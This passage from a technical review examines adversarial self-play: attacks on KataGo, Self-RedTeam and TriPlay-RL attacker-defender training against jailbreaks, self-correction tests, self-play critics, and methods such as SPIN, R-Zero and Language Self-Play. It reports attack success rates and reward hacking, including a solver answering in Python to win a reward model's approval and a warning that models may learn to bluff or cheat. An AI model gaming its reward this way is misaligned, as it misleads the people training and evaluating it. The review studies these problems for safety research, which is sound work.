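The attack without a ring was new. The adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating a board position then stopped KataGo from recapturing them. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from the latest ring attack to the training games. By May, the win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% for the attack without a ring and from 65% to 3% for the ring attack. After 293 GPU-days of additional training, the adversary with the larger ring then won 75% of games against the same version of KataGo.

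The second defence resembled the alternating rounds of Yun and colleagues, except that each new attacker started from the previous one. During its training rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time when it had 256 visits per move, and it could still defend against the earlier ones.

Training against an external adversary that learns still didn't make KataGo robust. All the adversaries in the series used a ring, but its size, its position and the shape of the group inside varied. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences hardly matter to a human defender, since anyone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all. KataGo, however, had to learn each variation separately. The adversaries also explored only a small part of the possible attacks, so the failure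 may reflect both a lack of variety and poor generalisation.

The rounds did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had won 97% against an undefended KataGo. The defended version was slightly weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the undefended version with equal search.

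Computation limited the number of rounds. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to block known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training adversaries to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, and they recommend developing faster ways to find attacks. They also suggest training with a population of opponents.

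The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board first and might therefore evaluate large rings poorly. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Like KataGo, it learned from its own games, and it reached the level of top human professionals. A ring attack beat it in 78% of games. The adversary's total computation was nearly five times the defender's, but most of this came from earlier training against KataGo. The extra training against the new program took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the program itself. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on a convolutional design, so self-play, or deep learning more generally, is the likelier cause.

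### When an adversary removes a player's moves

In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied a different threat to players trained by self-play. An adversary learns which legal actions to take away from one player, but must always leave at least one. The experiment that compares learning and fixed opponents uses Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and two actions. In one condition, a single agent plays both sides and keeps learning. In the other, the opponent is a copy frozen before the removals begin.

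The restricted player lost an average of 0.975 (±0.09) per hand to the learning opponent and 0.841 (±0.36) to the frozen one. Kujur concludes that self-play amplifies the damage, but the two ranges overlap, so the difference could be chance. The conclusion is still plausible, because removing one of two actions forces the player's move, and an opponent that keeps learning can exploit that predictability. The experiment also doesn't compare self-play with an outside adversary, because both opponents were copies of the player.

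Separating the players didn't prevent the damage. In Kuhn poker, the loss was 0.948 per hand whether the players shared one table of learned values or each had their own. In Leduc poker, a larger game, the restricted player lost 1.53 per hand when each player had its own neural network, compared with 2.57 in the main experiment, where they shared one. Separation may therefore have reduced the damage in Leduc, if the two experiments were otherwise comparable. In all of these games the player does badly mainly because it has lost its options, whereas KataGo had a saving move and didn't choose it.

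### What carries over to language models

The rules of Go decide who wins, so a faulty judge can't explain KataGo's failure. A language model in self-play could miss attacks for the same reason KataGo did, and its judge's mistakes add to the problem. It also faces a wider range of possible attacks, because an attacker can write almost any text, while a Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves per turn. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in such open-ended settings than in Go.

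Other differences make the comparison less discouraging. KataGo learned without human games, while a language model starts with a vast amount of human writing, which may include descriptions of attacks that its own self-play would never discover. In Self-RedTeam, an attack is a single message, so the attacker gets a reward as soon as one works, without having to play dozens of apparently bad moves first. A language model can also refuse a suspicious request, though this makes it somewhat less useful, while a Go player has no comparable safe reply.

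The Go experiments also suggest a stricter test for language models, which is to train a new attacking model against the finished defender. KataGo's May 2024 version looked almost immune to the known attacks until someone trained a new adversary against it. In their tests with adaptive attackers, Liu and colleagues didn't train a new attacking model this way. Such a model might find weaknesses that the existing attackers miss, particularly if it didn't start as a copy of the defender.

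## Does self-correction emerge when a model trains against its own copy?

Training against a copy can remove faults from a model, but the self-play experiments so far don't show that it teaches the model to notice its own mistakes as it answers. Researchers use "self-correction" for at least three different things:

- In revision, the model notices a mistake while it is writing an answer and changes course. Its weights stay the same.
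- In repair, the model's own attacker finds an input that the model handles badly, and training changes the weights so that it handles such inputs better.
- In review, a critic trained from the same model checks the answer, and the model tries again if the critic objects.

A model can have one of these without the others. A repaired model may answer correctly the first time and so have nothing to revise. Another model may revise well but still make the same first mistake every time.

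Self-RedTeam and Safety Self-Play, which also replays past failures, both show repair, since their defenders gave fewer harmful answers after training. But these defenders practise on an attacker's messages and are never given their own half-written, faulty answers to correct. Revision could still develop in the private reasoning that Self-RedTeam's players write before they answer. If a defender's reasoning starts out in favour of a harmful request but ends in a refusal, rewarding the refusal makes the whole sequence more probable, including the reversal.

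### Private reasoning in Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues report that the players "spontaneously develop" hidden reasoning, although the starting models had no training in reasoning privately before an answer. "Spontaneously" is too strong, because each role instruction requires the player to think before answering and ends with a marker that opens the reasoning, so the first word the model writes counts as reasoning. The format reward then reinforces this layout, as does the added fine-tuning in runs that include it.

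The reward doesn't specify what the reasoning should contain, and the judge never sees it. A line of thought becomes more probable only when it leads to an output that earns a high reward. The players' planning could therefore have developed through the game, even though the game didn't create their habit of writing a plan.

A model may not need an opponent to learn to reason before answering. The Defender-Only baseline, which trains on stored requests, seems to have used the same reasoning format. On Qwen2.5-14B, this baseline and self-play with reasoning lowered the conversation score by about the same amount, while self-play without reasoning didn't lower it. To show that self-play produces the reasoning, a developer would have to remove the format reward and the instruction to think first, then check whether the players still reasoned.

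The reasoning had mixed effects on safety. With it, the Llama defenders refused fewer harmless requests, but partly because they became less cautious. The defender trained from the Llama model whose refusals had been removed gave harmful answers to 53.6% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests with reasoning, compared with 6.2% without it. With reasoning, the two larger Qwen models gave fewer harmful answers and still answered about as many harmless requests, which is better evidence that reasoning helps a defender distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

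In a few of the published outputs, the model reconsiders its first judgement. In one, the defender considers whether a suspicious arrangement might be legitimate and concludes that it isn't. In another, a Llama attacker starts looking for an acceptable purpose behind a harmful request, then refuses to write the attack. Liu and colleagues attribute refusals like this to the starting model's safety training. These examples are only anecdotal, because they don't count how often the reasoning overturns a first judgement or whether this becomes more common during training.

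### Why models miss their own errors

Early research on unaided self-correction was discouraging. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites 2024 work by Huang and colleagues, who found that a model gives poor feedback on its own answers when it has no reference answers to check them against. Other teams that year traced the problem to difficulty detecting and locating errors. Most of these methods asked the model, in a separate prompt, to review a finished answer.

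Reinforcement learning has since produced models that revise as they go, such as DeepSeek-R1. When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, an output with a corrected mistake gets the same reward as a flawless one. Human demonstrations rarely contain such corrections, because people prefer polished answers. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however". The median example in five ordinary fine-tuning datasets contained none, while the medians in two large datasets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170.

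A model learns this kind of revision by practicing on problems whose answers a program can check. Neither this practice nor the retraining on a model's own outputs that Douglas and colleagues studied requires an opponent.

Tsui designed a test to separate two reasons why a model might leave an error uncorrected: it may not know better, or it may know better and fail to use that knowledge. The test puts the same error in two places. In one condition, the error is in the user's message. In the other, it is in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. For example, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 can come from the user or from the model. Tsui then calculates

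gap = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages but only 20% of the same errors in its own replies, its recovery rate is 75% lower there. Tsui calls this gap the "self-correction blind spot". "Gap" is clearer here because "blind spot" could suggest a class of inputs that an attacker could look for.

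The test uses 286 trivial questions, 1,313 multi-step arithmetic problems with planted errors, and 448 problems with errors that language models had made. Across 14 openly available models that answer without reasoning first, the average gap was 64.5%. It was 62.8% in tests of logic and object tracking, so the problem isn't confined to mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 41.4%.

Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. These are the shares of problems on which each model reached the right answer after an error in its own reply, in per cent:

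| Model | Without reasoning | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, compared with DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off or on | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off or on | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

Each Qwen3 model is a single network that can run with reasoning on or off, so it already had the knowledge it needed and mostly failed to use it when reasoning was off. However, every problem in the test contains an error, so a model that always changed its answer after "Wait" could score well and still change correct answers to wrong ones elsewhere.

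Training can also reduce the gap, which shrank by 76.0% when Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models. The test problems were mathematical, but over 98% of the examples were on other subjects, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of checking.

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their internal activations differ in a consistent direction depending on whether an error is in the user's message or the model's own reply. Subtracting that difference at one layer generally made the models correct more errors in their own replies. "Wait" barely moves the activations in this direction, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

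Reasoning models had little or no gap between their correction rates for errors in user messages and errors in their own replies, but a model with a small gap doesn't necessarily correct most errors. On the problems with real errors, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recovered from 49.1% of the errors in user messages and 48.9% of those in its own replies.

The large average gap also depends on planted errors, most of which the model would never have made. In a second test, Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them, which wouldn't change when the mistakes came from a user.

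This second test matters most for self-play. A copy receives the model's output as someone else's text, which should remove the difficulty that models have with errors in their own replies. Tsui suggests that systems of several models might benefit from this. But if an untrained copy catches at most about a tenth of the mistakes that the original left uncorrected, most of the benefit has to come from training the copy to look for them. Nobody seems to have run Tsui's test on a model before and after self-play, which would show directly whether self-play improves revision.

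### A critic trained from the same model

In *SPC* (self-play critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to find errors in mathematical solutions by playing it against another copy that planted them. Part of the motivation was a 2025 analysis by Yancheng He and colleagues, who found that little of the self-criticism in reasoning models' long outputs was effective.

Before the game starts, both copies train on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. The copy that plants errors, which Chen and colleagues call the sneaky generator, learns from 13,000 examples in which GPT-4 explains how to turn a correct step into an incorrect one. The critic learns from 21,800 critiques. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs drafted the critiques, GPT-4 shortened them, and the human labels were used to remove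 wrong ones. Chen and colleagues present SPC as a way to avoid labelling steps by hand, which is true only of the game itself.

The game runs as follows:

1. One of three openly available models, the solver, writes a step-by-step solution. The program picks a step from a solution that reached the right answer.
2. The generator chooses one of five types of error and rewrites the step so that it is wrong but looks right.
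3. The solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The program keeps the pair only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered step.
4. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the altered step. It writes a short critique and labels the step correct or incorrect.
5. If the critic finds the error, it earns +1 and the generator −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

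The generator also earns −1 when its altered step fails the test in step 3. The critic's training includes unaltered steps, so it can't win by calling every step wrong. Self-RedTeam uses harmless seeds for the same purpose.

Step 3 serves as a judge and needs only the known answer to each problem. It also discards errors that the solver recovers from, so the critic trains on errors that the solver fails to correct by itself. But in this form the method requires a final answer to check, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

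They tested the critic on three sets of steps that people had labelled. Half the steps in each set are correct, so guessing scores 50%. The scores, in per cent, were as follows:

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| After the initial fine-tuning | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| After round 1 of the game | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| After round 2 of the game | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
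| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |

The game improved the critic on all three sets, and the final critic outperformed a reasoning model of the same size. But more than half of the total gain on each set came from the initial fine-tuning, which relied on human labels and other models.

The game also improved error detection less than these averages suggest. On DeltaBench, which contains long outputs from reasoning models, the critic caught 64.0% of the incorrect steps before the game and 52.8% after it. Its average rose because the share of correct steps it recognised increased from 45.9% to 68.2%. On PRM800K, it improved by 2.7 points on incorrect steps and 7.0 points on correct ones. Much of what the critic learned was to stop objecting to sound reasoning, which is useful but different from finding errors it used to miss.

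### How much the opponent's learning contributed

In round 1, the critic faced a generator that had not yet learned anything from the game, so its opponent was fixed while it collected experience. The critic gained 6.9 points on ProcessBench during the game, 6.0 of them in this round. On PRM800K, it gained more in round 2, which accounted for 3.0 of its 4.8 points.

In the first attempt at round 2, the updated generator fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on these games lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting. They then matched the updated generator against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and retrained the original critic on these games and those from round 1. Its final score was 77.7%.

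Chen and colleagues conclude that players learn more from evenly matched games, which supports part of Irving and colleagues' case for self-play. But the two copies didn't stay evenly matched by themselves, so the developers had to bring back an older critic. The final critic also trained on about twice as many games as the round 1 critic. A second batch of games against the original generator would have shown whether the opponent's learning or the extra data made the difference, but Chen and colleagues report no such run.

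Two other controls are more informative. One removed the comparison between right and wrong judgements of the same step, which came from having the critic judge each altered step four times in round 1. Without it, the critic reached 75.0% on ProcessBench instead of 76.8%. The other removed the generator's penalty for altered steps that didn't stop the solver. The share of its steps that did stop the solver then fell from 21.5% before the game to 12.1%, whereas the full method raised it to 33.6%. A generator trained only to fool the critic can apparently come to make fewer real errors. Similarly, the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained alone against a fixed defender drifted from the seed's intent.

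The generator was the weaker player from the start, fooling the original critic in 20.6% of games. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in attacks on AI agents, where a model diagnoses failed attacks against it better than it proposes new ones.

### Using the critic while another model answers

Chen and colleagues also had the critic check a solver's work one step at a time. If the critic objected to a step, the solver rewrote it, up to five times. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised accuracy from 47.0% to 54.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 78.0% to 83.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. A simpler method, having each solver write five solutions and taking the most common answer, did about as well, with scores of 55.6% and 82.0%. Combining the two methods gave the best results, 62.8% and 85.2%.

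DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already reasons at length, improved from 87.7% to 92.3% on MATH500 with the critic's help. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, its score fell from 53.8% to 52.6%, but the drop is probably noise because the contest has only 30 problems.

None of the three solvers in these tests is Qwen2.5-7B, the model the critic was trained from. The results show that a critic trained from one model can review the work of others, including larger ones, but not that it can catch the mistakes of its own starting model, with which it is most likely to share gaps in knowledge. Chen and colleagues could test this by running the critic on Qwen2.5-7B's solutions, alongside a critic trained in the same way from another model family.

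## How is this related to models that improve themselves?

Self-improving training is a broad name for methods in which a model learns from data it produced itself. Authors tend to say "self-evolving" when the model also writes its own tasks and the cycle repeats. Adversarial self-play fits both descriptions, and OpenAI has claimed that its own safety training includes a self-improving loop. Readers can't tell from either name how much outside help a method uses. *Dr. Zero* (2026), for instance, trains a question writer and an answerer from one base model without human-written questions or answers, but both rely on an outside search environment.

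We can compare these methods by what sets the task, what answers it, what scores the answer, and what stays fixed during training. In Self-RedTeam, one network both sets and answers the task, and only the judge and the seed requests stay fixed.

### Learning from an earlier version of the model

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed an early method called SPIN. It starts from a model that has already trained on a dataset of prompts with good answers. Each round has three steps:

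1. A frozen copy of the current model writes its own answer y′ to each prompt x.
2. The model trains to prefer the dataset's answer y to y′.
3. The newly trained model becomes the opponent in the next round.

Training minimises

E [ ℓ( λ log [ p_θ(y | x) / p_t(y | x) ] − λ log [ p_θ(y′ | x) / p_t(y′ | x) ] ) ], where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

Here p_t is the frozen model, p_θ is the model in training, and λ controls how far each round moves the model in training. The loss falls when the dataset's answer gains more probability, relative to the frozen model, than the model's earlier answer does. AdvGame's preference loss has the same form, but a judge picks the better answer. SPIN needs no judge because it always treats the dataset's answer as the better one.

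Learning stops when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's. At that point y and y′ are interchangeable, so the difference inside ℓ averages zero for any new weights. Because ℓ is convex, the average loss then can't be lower than ℓ(0), which the current weights already give. If the distributions still differ, Chen and colleagues prove that, for some value of λ, other weights would give a lower loss.

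They also show what an ideal round would do:

p_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) · [ p_data(y | x) / p_t(y | x) ]^(1/λ)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The first makes up 80% of the answers in the dataset and 20% of the model's answers. With λ = 2, its share of the model's answers rises to 50%, 67%, 74% and 77% over four rounds, so each round adds less than the last.

In the experiments, the gains shrank over successive rounds. A version of Mistral 7B started with an average score of 58.14 over six tests. It gained 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second, and about 1.04 in the last two combined, reaching 63.16. Ordinary fine-tuning for two more passes over the full dataset added less than one point.

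The answers in SPIN's dataset came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that its creators produced with OpenAI's models, so the model was learning to imitate a stronger model. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the answers as human, and they accept that these answers limit how well the model can perform. SPIN's opponent answers the prompts as it normally would and doesn't search for failures.

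### A word game with a fixed rule

In SPAG, the method in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, one model plays both sides of a real contest called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker sees a target word and, without saying it first, tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The defender tries to work out the word and can announce a guess at any time, winning if it is correct and losing if it is wrong. If neither player has won after a set number of turns, the game is a tie. A program can decide the winner by checking the words, so the players can't win by impressing a lenient judge.

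The models first learned the game by imitating GPT-4, which had played it with 30,000 different words. They then played three rounds against themselves. The attacker learned only from games it had won, and so did the defender. Self-play training also included general instruction data, to preserve the model's other abilities. The scores below are geometric means over eight tests of reasoning and knowledge:

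| Stage | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| After imitating GPT-4 | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| After imitation and general instruction data | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| After three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

The third row is the fairest baseline for self-play because it includes the other two sources of improvement. Compared with that baseline, self-play contributed about 1.4 points of LLaMA's 3.4-point gain and 1.0 of Baichuan's 2.5.

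The developers also tried self-play on two guessing games in which the players don't compete. Both left LLaMA-2 slightly worse than before any training. This suggests that competition helps, although the developers think one of the games did poorly because it covered too few topics. They also warn that a model may learn to bluff or cheat to win, and they haven't studied whether theirs did.

### Questions of middling difficulty

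Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, went further and had the model write the tasks as well. They start a challenger and a solver from the same base model and train them separately, so the two have a shared initialisation but not shared weights. The challenger writes mathematics questions and the solver answers them. Each round runs as follows:

1. The challenger writes questions, and a frozen solver answers each one ten times. The program treats the most common answer as correct and records p̂, the share of answers that agree with it.
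2. The challenger trains for five steps on a reward that depends on p̂.
3. The challenger, now frozen, writes 8,000 new questions. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree.
4. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps. An answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer from before and 0 if it doesn't.

The challenger's reward is

r = max( 0, 1 − 2 |p̂ − ½| − r_rep )

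The penalty r_rep is the share of the batch taken up by questions with similar wording. Without it, the reward depends on agreement alone:

| Answers that agree, out of ten | Challenger's reward | Kept for the solver? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | No |
| 8 | 0.4 | No |
| 6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | No |

If six answers agree but similar questions make up a tenth of the batch, the reward falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

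Huang and colleagues favour questions of medium difficulty because reinforcement learning needs answers that earn different rewards. If a fraction p of the answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

They tested the solver after three rounds on seven sets of mathematics problems. One baseline trained the solver on questions from a challenger that never learned, so the results also bear on the choice between a fixed and a learning opponent. These are the average scores:

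| Starting model | Before training | Fixed challenger | Learning challenger | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 52.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 36.6 |

The learning challenger did better on all four models. Its learning accounts for about two thirds of the gain on Qwen3-4B but only one third on Qwen3-8B.

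The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. The abstract of *R-Zero* gives a gain of 7.54 points on general reasoning for Qwen3-4B, but the project page shows that this average includes mathematics. On three general tests alone, the paper's later version reports a rise from 26.3 to 31.2.

### What happened over more rounds

As the challenger improved, its questions became harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of those from the third. The most common answer also became less reliable. Huang and colleagues checked it against GPT-4o's answers and, in a separate analysis, against Gemini's. They also tried a version with one network in both roles. All the figures are for Qwen3-4B, and the first three rows describe the standard method:

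| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels correct according to GPT-4o, % | 79.0 | 69.0 | 63.0 | not reported |
| Labels correct according to Gemini, % | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |
| Average mathematics score | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| One network: labels correct according to Gemini, % | 63.4 | 46.6 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| One network: average mathematics score | 47.3 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 |

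The two graders differ by 8 to 14 points, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but it fell steeply by both measures. Wrong labels don't fully explain why the scores dropped. The 4B solver was still improving when Gemini judged half its labels wrong, while a 0.6B solver began to decline when about 70% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on a model's own output also reduces variety and amplifies its biases. Even after the drop in round four, the 4B solver scored about four points higher than the base model.

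In R-Zero, sharing weights between the question writer and the solver made the results worse from the first round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence when both come from the same model. But both also come from the same model in the standard method, so the cause must be sharing weights during training. Safety Self-Play did better with shared weights. The difference may be due to scoring. Safety Self-Play has a separate judge, whereas R-Zero uses the solver's own answers as labels, so anything that biases the solver also corrupts the reward.

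### How a challenger differs from an attacker

R-Zero's challenger earns the most when the solver succeeds about half the time, while an attacker earns the most when the defender always fails. Suppose the right answers are known, and the attacker's reward is simply the other player's failure rate:

| Other player's success rate | Challenger's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
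| 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Training therefore gives a challenger no incentive to find questions that the solver always gets wrong, although these are the blind spots that matter most for robustness. R-Zero has no correct answers to check against, so if the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, the question looks like one that is too easy. This makes a rise in average mathematics scores poor evidence that this kind of training exposes blind spots.

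In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained one network both to write instructions as a challenger and to follow them as a solver. A separate reward model scores the responses, and the challenger's reward, like an attacker's, is the negative of the solver's average score. After 500 steps, a typical instruction was a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, one was a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres with a single scuba tank of air. Such requests can lower a solver's score without revealing a weakness that training could correct.

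A method can also combine the two aims. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that edits images to make a model misread them. The attacker earns 1 if the model answers a question about the image wrongly twice in a row, 0.2 if the edit is valid but doesn't cause this, and 0 if the edit damages the objects that the question is about. A valid edit leaves those objects intact, so the original answer should still be right.

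The attacker earns the most reward when the defender fails outright, but the defender trains only on images that it reads correctly in three to seven of ten attempts. This filter discards attacks that always work, which produce no correct readings for reinforcement learning to reinforce. In safety training, a developer can still use such attacks by supplying the right response, as Yun and colleagues did with refusals.

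### Why the loops stall or drift

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that methods such as R-Zero and Absolute Zero commonly improve quickly at first, then become unstable as the question writer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. R-Zero's filter and its penalty for repetition are meant to prevent this. Removing the filter lowered Qwen3-4B's average on the general tests from 31.2 to 26.7, and removing the penalty lowered its mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8.

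A middling score doesn't guarantee a useful question either. The solver's answers may disagree because the question is hard or because it is ambiguous. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, argues that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is. A question can confuse the solver without teaching it anything about using tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several variants of the solver disagree.

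Majority voting can also reinforce an error. Suppose six of the solver's ten answers to a question are the same wrong answer and the other four are right. The challenger earns 0.8 for the question, and the program keeps it with the wrong answer as its label. If the solver then writes five more answers, three with that wrong answer and two right, the wrong ones earn 1 and the right ones earn 0. After normalisation, their advantages are +0.82 and −1.22, so training makes the mistake more likely. Once nine out of ten answers give the wrong answer, the filter removes the question as too easy and the solver stops training on it. KataGo's misjudgement of ring positions persisted in a similar way.

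*JURY-RL* (2026) uses formal proofs to check the majority answer. When the check is inconclusive, the method penalises the majority answer and distributes rewards among the others, with a stronger correction when the majority is larger. Giving every answer a reward of zero would be safe but would teach the model nothing. In the example above, the penalty would push the solver away from the confirmed mistake. But the method can also penalise a correct majority answer that the verifier couldn't prove.

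The players may also learn to exploit whatever supplies their score. In some of Kuba and colleagues' runs, the solver answered most requests in Python, even when code was plainly unhelpful, because the reward model scored such answers highly. The researchers added a second score, in which a frozen copy of the starting model rates each exchange from 0 to 7 for clarity and usefulness. Both players receive this score, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the challenger gains by writing sensible requests. The researchers report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But the rater is a copy of the starting model, so it may miss the same flaws that the players do.

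### What each method takes from outside

*Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids majority voting by running computer code as an outside check on answers. One network proposes and solves three kinds of coding task, which involve reasoning forward from premises, back from a result to its cause, and from examples to a general rule. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero improved mathematics scores less than R-Zero did on all four models, but R-Zero had trained on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on code. On the general tests, Absolute Zero did better on OctoThinker-3B (16.0 to 11.1), and the two were nearly tied on Qwen3-8B.

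In Language Self-Play, a model writes its own instructions but relies on an outside reward model. Kuba and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B in three ways and had GPT-4o compare each result with the original model. Reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions won 40.9% of comparisons, self-play with an added quality score won 40.6%, and purely competitive self-play won 40.1%. Because of ties, the original model would win only about a third of comparisons with itself, so these figures are better than they look. All three methods used the same reward model, so the result suggests that self-written instructions can replace an existing set when a good reward model is available, but not that a model can do without one.

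*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to safety and also trains the scorer. An attacker, a defender and an evaluator train in turn. The evaluator sorts the defender's answers into three kinds. An unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a plain refusal earns 0, and a safe answer with useful guidance earns +1. This avoids the bias toward flat refusals in Self-RedTeam's reward.

After 16 rounds, the 14B attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 21.8% to 67.8%. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the 14B defender fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on one safety test and from 31.5% to 4.6% on another. The defender's scores on four tests of general ability changed by about a point or less, though none of those tests measures over-refusal. The evaluator also became more accurate, but Tan and colleagues tested it only on examples where two labelling methods agreed,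 which probably excluded many of the hardest cases.

The evaluator doesn't learn from the game alone. Several outside models vote on each answer, and their votes become its training labels. The table compares these arrangements:

| Method | Who sets the task | Who answers | Who or what scores | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | A stored set of prompts | The current model | Nobody, as the dataset's answer always wins | The prompts and answers |
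| SPAG | A word list and the attacker | The same network, as defender | A rule about the target word | The words, the rule, GPT-4's games and instruction data |
| R-Zero | A learning challenger | A separate solver | The solver's majority vote | Little beyond the developers' instructions and scoring rules |
| Absolute Zero | The network | The same network | A program that runs code | The program |
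| Language Self-Play | The network | The same network | A reward model, with or without a frozen copy | The reward model |
| TriPlay-RL | An attacker that rewrites stored requests | A separate defender | A learning evaluator | The stored requests and the votes of other models |
| Self-RedTeam | The network, which rewrites stored requests | The same network | A frozen classifier | The stored requests and the classifier |

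SPC, the self-play critic, also relied on known answers.

### Where the limits stood in 2026

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that self-play depends on two safeguards, one controlling which examples enter training and the other tying the reward to something real. According to a study it describes, self-play normally collapses when either fails. R-Zero has the first safeguard but largely lacks the second, because its rewards come from agreement among the solver's own answers. Safety self-play usually has an outside judge, which keeps the model from confirming its own errors by vote, but the judge's errors can still affect training.

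The quality of the check seems to limit how much a model can gain. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested games in which a model writes answers and verifies them. Gemma 4B improved by about 10% on logic puzzles with definite answers. After training on open-ended prompts, it gained only 1.6% on one mathematics test and 2.9% on another. This is probably because the model can't reliably judge open-ended solutions, but the prompts also differed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Unreliable judging is a concern for safety training, where whether an answer is harmful often depends on context. *J-Zero* (2026) includes a judge in the loop alongside the challenger and solver.

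Some developers have reintroduced human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's challenger a few human-written examples and trains the solver on medium-difficulty questions, both human-written and generated. Huang and colleagues instead used human data after self-play. Training Qwen3-4B on labelled mathematics problems alone gave an average score of 49.0. Running R-Zero first raised this to 51.3 with two rounds, but only to 49.6 with three. On Qwen3-8B, the score was 53.2 with labelled problems alone and 56.8 when three rounds of R-Zero came first. Self-generated questions can therefore improve on the results of human data alone, but on the smaller model the benefit had shrunk by the third round, before the solver's own scores began to fall.

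## What happens when the opponent is a population of models?

A model that trains against one opponent can lose the ability to beat earlier ones, and an attacker with one target can end up using a single tactic. Developers try to prevent both problems by training against a population of many opponents at once. DeepMind did this in 2019 for the video game StarCraft II. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained against a collection of defenders.

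### Playing against earlier versions

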